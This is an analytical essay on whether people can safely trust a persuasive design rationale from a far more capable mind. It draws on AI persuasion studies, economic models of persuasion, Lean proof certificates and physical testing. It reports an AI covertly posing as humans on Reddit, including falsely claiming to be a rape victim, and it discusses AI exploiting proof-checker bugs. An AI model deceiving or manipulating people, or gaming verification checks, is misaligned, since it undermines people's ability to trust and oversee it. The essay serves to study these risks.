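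People can also find advice convincing without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated an AI adviser as much more convincing and trustworthy than a human one. Yet they planned to give £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't told the AI to persuade anyone, and it mostly agreed with whatever people already wanted to do. Participants saw the more agreeable advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative, which is worrying because a manipulator could easily flatter people.

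*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026) comes closest to testing a harmful decision. It reports an online experiment in which people chose between two virtual investment funds. One was strictly better, so the right choice didn't depend on personal taste. A chatbot raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and cut it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Humans who were paid to promote a fund had less influence.

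The chatbot was just as influential when participants thought it belonged to a bank and knew that the bank had an interest in their choice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), however, reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive in a policy campaign. The results may differ because people already expect a bank to have an interest, so hearing about it tells them little. A committee would presumably expect an alien sender to want something too.

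The funds were virtual, and in all these studies the participants were volunteers who answered alone and wouldn't be held responsible if they were wrong. A committee member has a reputation to lose and has to live with the consequences of building the power plant. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that higher stakes could change their results, and that people who wouldn't choose to join such conversations might respond differently. No experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade a group of experts to build something they don't understand.

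### More computing power or better training?

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments give the best evidence on how persuasion grows as AI systems improve. The largest model they tested was trained with more than ten thousand times as much computing power as the smallest. Each tenfold increase was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. At that rate, adding 40 points would take about 25 tenfold increases, far more computing power than anyone could ever build.

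Changes in training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model, on 56,283 conversations, to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the AI wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models, whose developers had already trained them extensively.

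Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence also made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some well-known techniques from psychology and political campaigning, such as reframing an issue in terms of the reader's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. Information about the individual reader added less than half a point.

The same changes tended to make the models less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods may not be what persuaded people. They seem to be a by-product of trying to produce many claims quickly.

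The researchers estimated that the most persuasive AI possible with their methods, combining every feature that helped, would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In the 2026 experiments, newer models instructed to use facts moved opinions by 13 or 14 points, up from 10.6 for the same instruction a year earlier, though the issues differed and the conversations were longer. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. This looks like steady improvement with no sign of a sudden jump, but stronger models have come out since.

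### Could persuasion become superhuman?

Superpersuasion is a hypothetical ability to persuade people far better than the most persuasive humans can. Beating debaters by five points in a text chat falls well short of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026) quotes him in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on why so little AI persuasion has appeared.

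A superior mind might be superpersuasive because it could search through far more arguments than any human and use only the best, or because it could model its readers better and so predict what would move them. The 2025 experiments tested weak versions of both ideas. Choosing the best of a dozen or so replies made the strongest models only slightly more persuasive, and information about the reader also added little. But each choice was between replies from one model with the same instructions, and the researchers regard the gain as a lower bound. The information about readers was also limited to things like age, party and a short statement of opinion, which is much less than an AI could learn from ten years of someone's email.

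The small gain from personal information suggests that a distant sender would lose little by not tailoring its message to each reader. But every model in these experiments had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which a sender thousands of light-years away would also lack.

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that benefits them and show them the evidence. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who became powerful in the US Senate by treating all 203 committee seats as possible trades. Johnson worked out who wanted what and arranged exchanges that left senators better off. Each exchange gained him influence, even though many senators disliked and distrusted him. An AI could search for such deals among far more people. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a minimum for how persuasive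 an AI could be, and he expects that minimum to be well above human level.

This seems plausible for an AI on Earth, which can learn what people want and make them offers. A sender of a single letter can't negotiate, but it can guess that its readers want cheap energy and offer it. Binder also points out that a deal can benefit each party that accepts it but leave everyone worse off collectively. A country might be right to think it would gain from the device, so the sender wouldn't need to lie to it, even if the world would be worse off once every country had one.

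Sceptics think persuasion has a ceiling. The economist Bryan Caplan has said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study mentions influential theories that human psychology sets hard limits on how far people can be persuaded. The 2026 results offer some support for this view, because persuasive ability varied very little within each group of humans, typically by less than a point from the group's average. If brilliance helped much in a 14-minute chat, a few of the debaters should have been far more persuasive than the rest. This evidence is only suggestive, because champion debaters differ far less in ability from each other than from a superior intelligence.

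Evidence from outside the laboratory also favours the sceptics. Despite the experiments, Linch places current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional persuader, because he sees so little effect on the world. Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working. His subtitle is "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Simon, a researcher at Oxford, likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that an ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence.

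At least one study is an exception. Linch describes how researchers from Zurich covertly let GPT-4o post under false identities on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. It seems to have changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users, and among other fabrications it claimed to be a rape victim. But visitors to that forum have already agreed to listen to opposing views.

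An alien message would also have willing readers. Political persuasion is difficult in large part because people have fixed attitudes and pay limited attention. Neither would protect the committee, because nobody has a lifelong opinion about a device from another star and the whole world would be paying attention. The sceptics are probably right that AI will not soon change most voters' political views, but their evidence is much less reassuring about a question that is new to everyone.

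Prisons are a better argument that persuasion has a limit, since even clever and charming inmates talk their way out far less often than players in the AI-box games do. But no inmate is much cleverer than the cleverest staff, so we can learn little from prisons about how persuasive a much cleverer prisoner would be.

Caplan may well be right about his ten words, because they would have to overcome one of the strongest motives a person has. The committee's members have no comparable motive to reject a power plant. They would like cheap energy, they have agreed to consider the case for the plant, and their job includes approving designs that seem safe. If they couldn't tell that a rationale was wrong, it could lead them to a disastrous decision even if it were no more persuasive than one from a good human engineer.

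## When does a convincing explanation stop being evidence?

If readers can't tell wrong rationales from right ones, finding a rationale convincing gives them little reason to believe it. Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, makes this precise. It implies that two committees could read the same rationale, find it equally convincing and be right to draw very different conclusions.

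### What the twenty pages are worth

Suppose the committee is 50% sure that the power plant is safe. From experience with human engineers, its members expect a convincing rationale for 90% of safe designs and 10% of harmful ones. Given 100 safe designs and 100 harmful ones, they would then expect convincing rationales for 90 of the safe designs and 10 of the harmful ones. So if the rationale for this plant convinces the committee, it should become 90% sure that the plant is safe.

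Now suppose the sender can make 89% of harmful designs convincing. Of the same 200 designs, 90 safe ones and 89 harmful ones would be convincing, so the committee should be only 50.3% sure that a convincing design is safe, barely more than the 50% it started with. The committee could read the same pages as in the earlier case, but they are weaker evidence here because a harmful design would usually have come with equally convincing ones.

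The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, for the human engineers, and 90% divided by 89%, or about 1.01, for the more capable sender. Readers multiply their odds before reading by this ratio to get their odds after reading, so a ratio of 1 leaves a belief unchanged.

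Suppose also that a committee gains 1 from building the plant if the plant is safe and loses 5 if it is harmful. If the committee believes the plant is safe with probability *p*, it expects to gain *p* − 5(1 − *p*) from building, which is positive only when *p* is above five-sixths, or about 83%.

| Share of harmful designs with a convincing rationale | Likelihood ratio | Belief after reading | Average result of building |
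|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% | +0.4 |
| 18% | 5 | 83% | 0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% | −1.1 |
| 89% | 1.01 | 50.3% | −2.0 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 48% | −2.1 |

If a committee assumes the sender can make 10% of harmful designs convincing, but the true figure is 89%, it expects to gain 0.4 by building when the rationale is convincing but loses about 2 on average. If the true figure is 99%, a convincing rationale is slight evidence against the design. That could happen if hostile senders work harder on their prose than honest ones do.

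The committee needs much stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. If a harmful plant caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 5, the committee would need a likelihood ratio above 1,000, so it would have to be convinced by no more than about one harmful design in 1,100. To confirm that it met this standard, it would have to practise on thousands of harmful designs from a similar mind.

The committee won't know how able the sender is. Suppose it thinks the sender can make either 10% or 89% of harmful designs convincing, and that this ability doesn't depend on whether the current design is safe. With a loss of 5, building would make sense only if the committee were about 90% sure that the sender was the weaker kind. That confidence would be hard to justify if the message came from a superior intelligence.

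Even much weaker writers can bring the likelihood ratio close to 1. In the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers given a one-sided explanation accepted 75% of right answers and about 57% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.3, so a reader's acceptance should raise a 50% belief that the answer is right to just 57%.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists have studied when a rational person should listen to someone who wants something from them. In the simplest case, called cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the sender can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

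For example, suppose the plant's best power setting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The sender knows this value but wants the committee to choose a setting 10 points higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the setting it wants. If the committee believed exact numbers, the sender would exaggerate. The sender can credibly convey only whether the best setting is above or below 30. The committee would choose 15 if told "below" and 65 if told "above". When the best setting is exactly 30, the sender wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has nothing to gain by lying. If the sender wanted a setting 25 or more points too high, it could not credibly convey anything.

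A hostile sender might want the plant built whatever the facts are. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves that talk alone can't persuade a rational listener in this situation. If a message worked, the sender would use it for safe and harmful designs alike, so a listener who knew this would assign it a likelihood ratio of 1 and learn nothing from it.

Talk can be informative if the sender also cares what happens to the listener. In Little's version, the sender puts a weight *b* on getting its way and 1 − *b* on the listener choosing well, and it can be honest only if *b* is at most one half. The committee can't determine *b* from what the sender writes, because a sender with any value of *b* can write that it cares.

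### Facts that readers can check

Other economists assume that senders can withhold facts but can't lie about them. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), a seller offers a box of apples and may be vague about how many it contains. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to reveal the exact number, even when it is low and he has no competitors. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with many pieces of data about a product.

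This would work well for reading the twenty pages if its assumptions held. A committee that treated every silence as bad news would ask why the sender never mentions how the device behaves in oxygen, but a sender that had never encountered an atmosphere like Earth's might leave this out innocently. Milgrom's argument also requires buyers to notice when the seller is withholding something, and the committee can't notice the absence of facts about physics that nobody on Earth has discovered. Readers who assumed the worst about every possible omission would reject every honest sender too.

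Checking also has to take little time and effort. Grossman's example is a doctor who wants to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers, but whose listener might need four years of medical training to follow it. He suggests that when buyers can't verify quality, sellers can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. A warranty is informative because it costs the seller more if the product is bad. But a sender thousands of light-years away can't pay compensation, and if the plant did enough damage, no one would survive to claim it.

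When someone can consider only a few facts, those facts may be weak evidence even if they are all true and checkable. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only *k* facts, the seller may report the *k* most favourable. Suppose a safe device passes each of 100 independent tests with a probability of 90%, and a harmful one passes each with a probability of 50%. Twenty passes in twenty tests chosen at random would favour safety by about 127,000 to one. But either device would almost certainly pass at least twenty of the hundred, so if the seller chooses which twenty to report, twenty passes are almost no evidence of safety.

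### Persuading someone who knows what you are doing

A sender that cannot lie or hide results can still influence a rational reader if it chooses which investigation takes place. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must report the outcome honestly.

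The judge acquits everyone if she has no evidence and convicts 30% of defendants if she has perfect evidence. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for a conviction in this example. The judge convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

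The judge is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, so she is right 70% of the time. She would have been right just as often without any evidence. The prosecutor has gained a great deal and the judge is no less accurate on average, although 30 innocent people are in prison.

The sender of a design could do something similar by recommending a test for a small prototype. The committee would run the test itself and see the true result. If the committee starts out 50% sure that a plant is safe and loses 5 from a harmful one, the sender's best choice is a test that every safe plant passes and one harmful plant in five also passes. After a pass, the committee is 83% sure that the plant is safe and has no reason not to build it. It would build 60% of designs and, on average, do as well as if it never built anything.

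Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would benefit the sender more if the reader is rational, which limits the harm. A committee that started from the right probability and understood the sender's methods would build at most a fifth of harmful designs. If the loss from a harmful plant were 1,000, the committee would build at most one in a thousand harmful designs.

A rational reader who knows the sender's strategy can't lose on average, because she can always ignore the message and acts on it only when she expects to do at least as well. Little gives the related result that a rational reader's belief after the message, averaged over everything the sender might say, equals her belief before it. So if a convincing rationale would make the committee more confident, an unconvincing one must make it less confident. With the sender who makes 89% of harmful designs convincing,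 belief rises from 50% to 50.3% after a convincing rationale and falls to 48% after an unconvincing one. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is exactly 50%.

### Where the protection fails

A message can therefore do harm on average only if readers misjudge the sender, reason imperfectly, or let the explanation change how they interpret facts they already have.

People can easily misjudge the sender. The committee's members have spent their careers reading safety arguments by people about as clever as themselves, who had colleagues to answer to and reputations to lose. A harmful design with a convincing rationale may be rare among such people, but it would be a mistake to keep the 10% figure for an entirely different kind of writer. People also tend to forget that someone has selected what they see. Little cites evidence that heavy viewers of Fox News, a conservative American television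 channel, don't fully correct for its bias, though they could easily learn about it.

The judge in the prosecutor example works out the consequences of her evidence instantly and without error. Real people need explanations because their reasoning is limited. A perfect reasoner would already know every consequence of the physics she accepts, so a derivation from it would tell her nothing new. The committee does learn from derivations, so it can also learn something false from a bad one. An obfuscated argument, for example, contains a faulty step that nobody can feasibly locate.

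### When an explanation changes what the facts mean

Checking facts is usually a good defence, but it can fail if the persuader also supplies the interpretation. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who add no new facts and only propose an interpretation of the known ones. The paper assumes that people accept the proposed interpretation if it makes the known facts more probable than their own interpretation does.

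In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor assumes that all five had the same chance of success, and that every possible value of that chance was equally likely at the start. These assumptions are correct, and they give the sixth company a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur then says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter, which raises the estimate to 80%. This false story also fits the record better than the true one. Two failures followed by three successes had a probability of 8.3% under the false story but only 1.7% under the true one, so by this standard the investor should prefer the false story by five to one.

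The comparison is unfair because the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the record. A change could have happened at any of four points, and if the investor weighted them equally, the evidence for a change would shrink from 5:1 to about 2.3:1. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people don't make this correction, and note that even scientists have trouble with it.

The committee could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the first two of its five small prototypes fail and the next three work. If the rationale includes the claim that first attempts always fail because of impurities in the metal, the committee may dismiss both failures. Every fact in its report would still be true, and the committee would have observed each one itself.

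This method has limits. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an investor who thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time. When a fund has high returns, he becomes 43% sure that it is good. A broker might claim that only good funds ever have high returns. But high returns would then have had a probability of at most 20%, compared with 35% under the investor's own view, so he rejects the claim because it explains the returns less well. An explanation that fits at least as well as his own can make him at most 57% sure that the fund is good, which is 20% divided by 35%.

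In general, the highest belief a persuader can produce is the reader's starting belief divided by the probability of the facts under the reader's own theory. This limit can be strict when the facts are ordinary, but it disappears when they are astonishing. A device that worked by undiscovered physics might do something that had a one-in-a-million chance under the committee's own theories. Almost any explanation would fit the result better than those theories, so the committee would be most open to persuasion just after watching the device work.

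A distant sender wouldn't even need to know what the committee had observed. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies persuaders who supply several interpretations in advance, and readers who adopt whichever one best fits what they see. Suppose the committee is 50% sure that the plant is safe and thinks a safe plant and a harmful one are equally likely to overheat on a first trial. One page of the letter implies that a safe plant always overheats on its first run and a harmful one does so 10% of the time. Another page, about a different way of preparing the fuel, implies that a safe plant never overheats on its first run and a harmful one does so 90% of the time. The first page fits best if the trial overheats, and the second fits best if it doesn't, so the committee becomes 91% sure that the plant is safe in either case.

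No consistent interpretation could count both possible results of the trial in the plant's favor, because a rational reader who becomes more confident after one result has to become less confident after the other. The committee could protect itself by writing down, before the trial, which results would count against the plant.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume that readers can judge interpretations but can't come up with their own. This underestimates a committee of physicists, whose job includes devising explanations, though less so when the physics is entirely new to them. Rival explanations help even if they aren't true, because competing persuaders push one another towards explanations that make the facts look unsurprising, and unsurprising facts don't change anyone's mind much. An outside explanation can also benefit readers who would otherwise have no idea what their data meant.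 The *Online Appendix* to Schwartzstein and Sunderam's paper separates the benefit of replacing a poor interpretation with the true one from the effect of the persuader's slant, and shows that the total can be positive even when the slant does harm.

### Picking the most convincing draft

An ordinary writer could reach the 89% in the first calculation by producing many drafts. Suppose each draft for a harmful design has a 10% chance of convincing the committee, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* drafts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten drafts and 89% for twenty-one. If the sender can tell which draft will work and sends only that one, the committee sees one excellent rationale and doesn't know about the other drafts.

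A convincing explanation is still weak evidence if honest senders choose among drafts too. If having twenty-one drafts let them find a convincing explanation for practically every safe design, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.12, and the committee should be only 53% sure that the design is safe.

The hard part for the sender is predicting which draft will work. This may be one reason choosing among replies helped the commercial models so little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A distant sender might predict human reactions even less well, although bait copied from planet to planet would already have been through this kind of selection.

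Recipients can also cause the problem themselves. Suppose a message contains a hundred designs and the committee builds the one with the best rationale. A rationale's convincingness depends partly on how good the design is and partly on how well the sender argues for it. If these two parts are independent and follow bell curves, the design's expected quality, measured from the average, is

expected quality = convincingness × *V*q / (*V*q + *V*r)

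where *V*q is how much the designs vary in quality and *V*r is how much the rationales vary in persuasive skill. If the two vary equally, half of the winner's apparent superiority comes from its quality. If persuasive skill varies nine times as much, only a tenth does. Choosing from more designs makes the winner look better, but the fraction stays the same.

Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse. Milgrom describes companies bidding for the oil under a piece of land. Even if their estimates are right on average, the company that bids highest has probably overestimated. Experienced bidders lower their bids to allow for this, and a committee could likewise lower its opinion of the rationale that impressed it most. To choose the size of the correction, it would need to know how much of the variation in persuasiveness came from rhetoric.

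### Are true claims easier to defend?

A natural objection is that lying is harder than telling the truth. A liar has to invent details and keep them consistent with one another and with everything the reader knows, whereas true statements are automatically consistent. If so, harmful designs should have convincing rationales less often than harmless ones, and the likelihood ratio should stay above 1.

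Little's account of costly signals shows when the extra effort of writing a false case is enough to make a convincing case evidence. Suppose persuading the committee is worth 1 unit of effort to the sender, and a convincing case takes 0.5 units to write for a safe design and 2 for a harmful one. Only senders with safe designs would write one, so a convincing case would prove that the design is safe. If the sender becomes ten times as capable, the effort falls to 0.05 and 0.2 units. The false case still takes four times as much work as the true one, but both are now worth writing, so the committee can no longer tell them apart. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, finds in a more general model that as the disincentive to misreport becomes very small, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk.

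The committee could try to restore the difference by asking for a longer case. In this example, a case that took between five and twenty times as much work would again be worth writing only for a safe design. But to choose the right amount of work, the committee would have to know the sender's ability, and it would also have to be able to judge the longer case.

The truth can also be harder to argue for than a falsehood, because an honest sender has to describe the physics as it is, however strange it sounds, while a liar can choose the story readers will find most natural. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when the facts contradict what people already believe, a false interpretation that reconciles the two can be more compelling than the true one.

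The experiments on AI persuasion suggest that true claims have an advantage over false ones mainly when something enforces accuracy. In the study by Costello and colleagues, the researchers' instruction to be accurate, rather than the participants' own judgment, held back the AI that promoted conspiracy theories.

The advantage survives a large gap in ability when a false claim is impossible to support, not just laborious. If a sender claims that two numbers multiply to give a third, anyone can check by doing the multiplication, however intelligent the sender is. A sender also can't write a valid proof of a false statement, though it can write an invalid one that looks valid to a tired reader. The same goes for a prediction that the committee can test with its own instruments, but only if the prediction concerns the danger itself, since a harmful plant might produce exactly the promised amount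 of electricity for ten years.

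## Can recipients check a design without trusting its explanation?

A machine-checked proof is one of the few things people can safely accept from an author they don't trust. A computer program checks each step against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to be persuaded by the author. If the committee had such a proof that the power plant was safe, it could ignore the twenty pages. But nobody knows how to write "this plant is safe to build" as a statement that a computer could check. So the committee would have to test the plant and have critics look for mistakes instead, and a very capable sender could get a harmful design past both.

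### Proofs that persuade nobody

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and adds that hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of OpenAI's new proofs yet. He was still fairly sure that this one was right, because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

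The paper failed almost completely as an explanation, but that was no reason to doubt the theorem. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The quality of the writing doesn't affect whether a step passes this check.

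A month later, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and that Lean accepted it. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he did not yet understand the proof, but he believed it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through the argument.

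The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from later in November, has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, or about 350,000 pages at fifty lines a page. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson noted that nobody had so far needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. If the checker works, a certificate is overwhelming evidence that the proof is correct, however clever its author is.

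### What people still have to check

People still have to read the statement that the computer checked. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. They write, "It does not say that the statement means what you think it means."

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n when n is at least 3. It is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

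That mistake is harmless, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove the resulting statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. For example, the formal statement might be that the plant's core stays below 900 degrees whenever the absolute pressure is less than zero. Absolute pressure is never less than zero, so the statement is easy to prove, but the proof gives no assurance about the core's temperature in operation. Such a condition might be hard to spot in a long file.

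Some statements are also very long. One AI-written proof is of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. A reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what it actually proves, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult definitions. Lean code came with 290 OpenAI theorems, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a casual reader could easily have assumed so.

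A certificate also doesn't verify the prose around a proof. After the Aaronson-Ambainis proof came out, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson pointed out that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he had never expected to exist. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match the written proof that came with it. A hostile sender could likewise attach a misleading description of the result to a valid proof.

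An alien sender wouldn't know Lean, so people or AI systems would have to translate its proof. Errors in translating the steps would do little harm, because the checker would reject any step that no longer followed. An error in translating the statement being proved could go unnoticed, so the committee should write that statement itself.

The checker can fail too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number always leads to 1, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the file exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs. The file also got past an outdated version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious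 program could have used the kernel bug to prove anything.

The developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report. By October, users could recheck a proof with four additional checkers, one of which comes with a proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Joachim Breitner, who supervised the AI systems that wrote that checker, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit one until people fix the remaining problems. An AI on Earth could study the checkers for weaknesses, but a distant sender would have to guess what they were.

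A committee that has decided not to run any code from the message can still use a proof, but it has to be careful because Lean files can contain programs that run during checking. Xena's author put 13 million lines of AI-written Lean in a sandbox in case the code deleted his files. It is safer to treat the sender's proof purely as data and check it with a program that people wrote.

### Why nobody can prove the power plant safe

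The committee would have to define "safe" before it could prove that the plant is safe. It could list requirements, such as that the core never melts and no radiation escapes, but the list would cover only the dangers somebody had thought of. In 1928, chemists wanted a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) met both requirements. Even a perfect proof of this would not have revealed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, a danger that Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about in 1974.

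The committee could try a broader requirement, such as "the plant harms nobody". That would cover every kind of harm, but nobody has defined "harm" mathematically, and the members might disagree about whether a plant that slightly warmed the planet would be harmful.

A proof about a machine also depends on the equations that describe it. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal, and the explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons. A computer could have checked every line of their calculation without finding the mistake, because it lay in what they had assumed about the lithium.

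Even computers, which engineers build to follow exact rules, behave in ways their specifications leave out. In 2018, researchers published Spectre, an attack that can steal secrets from error-free programs by measuring differences in how long a processor's operations take. A proof that such a program always gives the right answer would not rule out the attack, because the proof doesn't cover timing.

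Proofs could still narrow the problem. Engineers might prove that the core stays below 900 degrees if certain equations hold and the materials have certain properties. The committee could then concentrate on testing those assumptions, which is much easier than judging twenty pages of prose. If the plant relies on undiscovered physics, the most important equations would come from the sender, but a proof would at least require the sender to state them explicitly, so vague wording could not conceal a false premise.

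### Does Löb's theorem rule out a proof of safety?

In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) imagine an AI-run space probe that meets a more advanced alien AI. They argue, based on a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem, that the probe could not prove the alien AI was safe even if it had the alien AI's entire code.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems (sets of axioms and rules) that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X is provable here, then X is true", it can also prove X. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. The Lean developers faced a related limit when they had to assume that set theory is consistent in order to prove one of their checkers consistent.

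Hein and Baxter have a probe search through every possible proof that an alien program is safe. They argue that the probe, being less capable than the program, can't prove "if my search finds a proof that the program is safe, then it is safe". They conclude that the probe can't prove the alien would react safely.

Löb's theorem doesn't support this conclusion. Any system that can prove X can easily prove "if X is provable, then X is true", and by Löb's theorem, any system that can prove the second statement can also prove X. So the probe can prove both statements or neither, and the theorem gives no reason to think it can prove neither. Hein and Baxter reach that conclusion from a separate assumption, that a program must be at least as powerful as another program to prove it safe.

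A checker doesn't have to follow the reasoning behind a design to verify what the design does. If a program reasoned brilliantly for a year in sealed memory, erased everything and then printed a zero, a much simpler program could prove that the first one only ever prints a zero, without following any of its reasoning. Similarly, the kernel of the Lean proof assistant checks proofs that it could never have found.

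A theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 comes closer to what Hein and Baxter need. It implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program will ever do some particular thing. But people can still prove things about particular programs, and an honest sender could write one that was easy to analyse. If nobody could analyse the sender's program, that would be a good reason not to run it.

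Hein and Baxter say their argument covers a limited formal case, and they are surely right that people often couldn't predict what a superior mind would do. But the power plant committee faces an earlier difficulty, because it has no formal version of "the plant is safe" that it could try to prove.

### Testing the plant

A physical test can reveal a danger that nobody listed. The committee could build one small plant somewhere remote, run it for several years, then build ten more and wait again. Building in stages would limit the damage from an accident, and the results wouldn't depend on the twenty pages.

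Trials without accidents are less reassuring than one might expect. If *n* independent trials produce no accidents, we can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose a hundred small plants run for ten years without an accident. That makes 1,000 plant-years, so the rate could still be as high as 0.3% per plant per year. At that rate, ten thousand plants would have about thirty accidents a year.

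The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same over time and at every scale. CFCs would have passed any trial in a single kitchen, because they damage the ozone layer only after huge numbers of appliances have leaked and the gas has spent years drifting upwards. A sender could design a harm of this kind on purpose, and a delay of decades would probably not deter one whose message took thousands of years to arrive. The plant might contain an alloy that fails after forty years, or give off a gas that is harmless until there is enough of it in the air.

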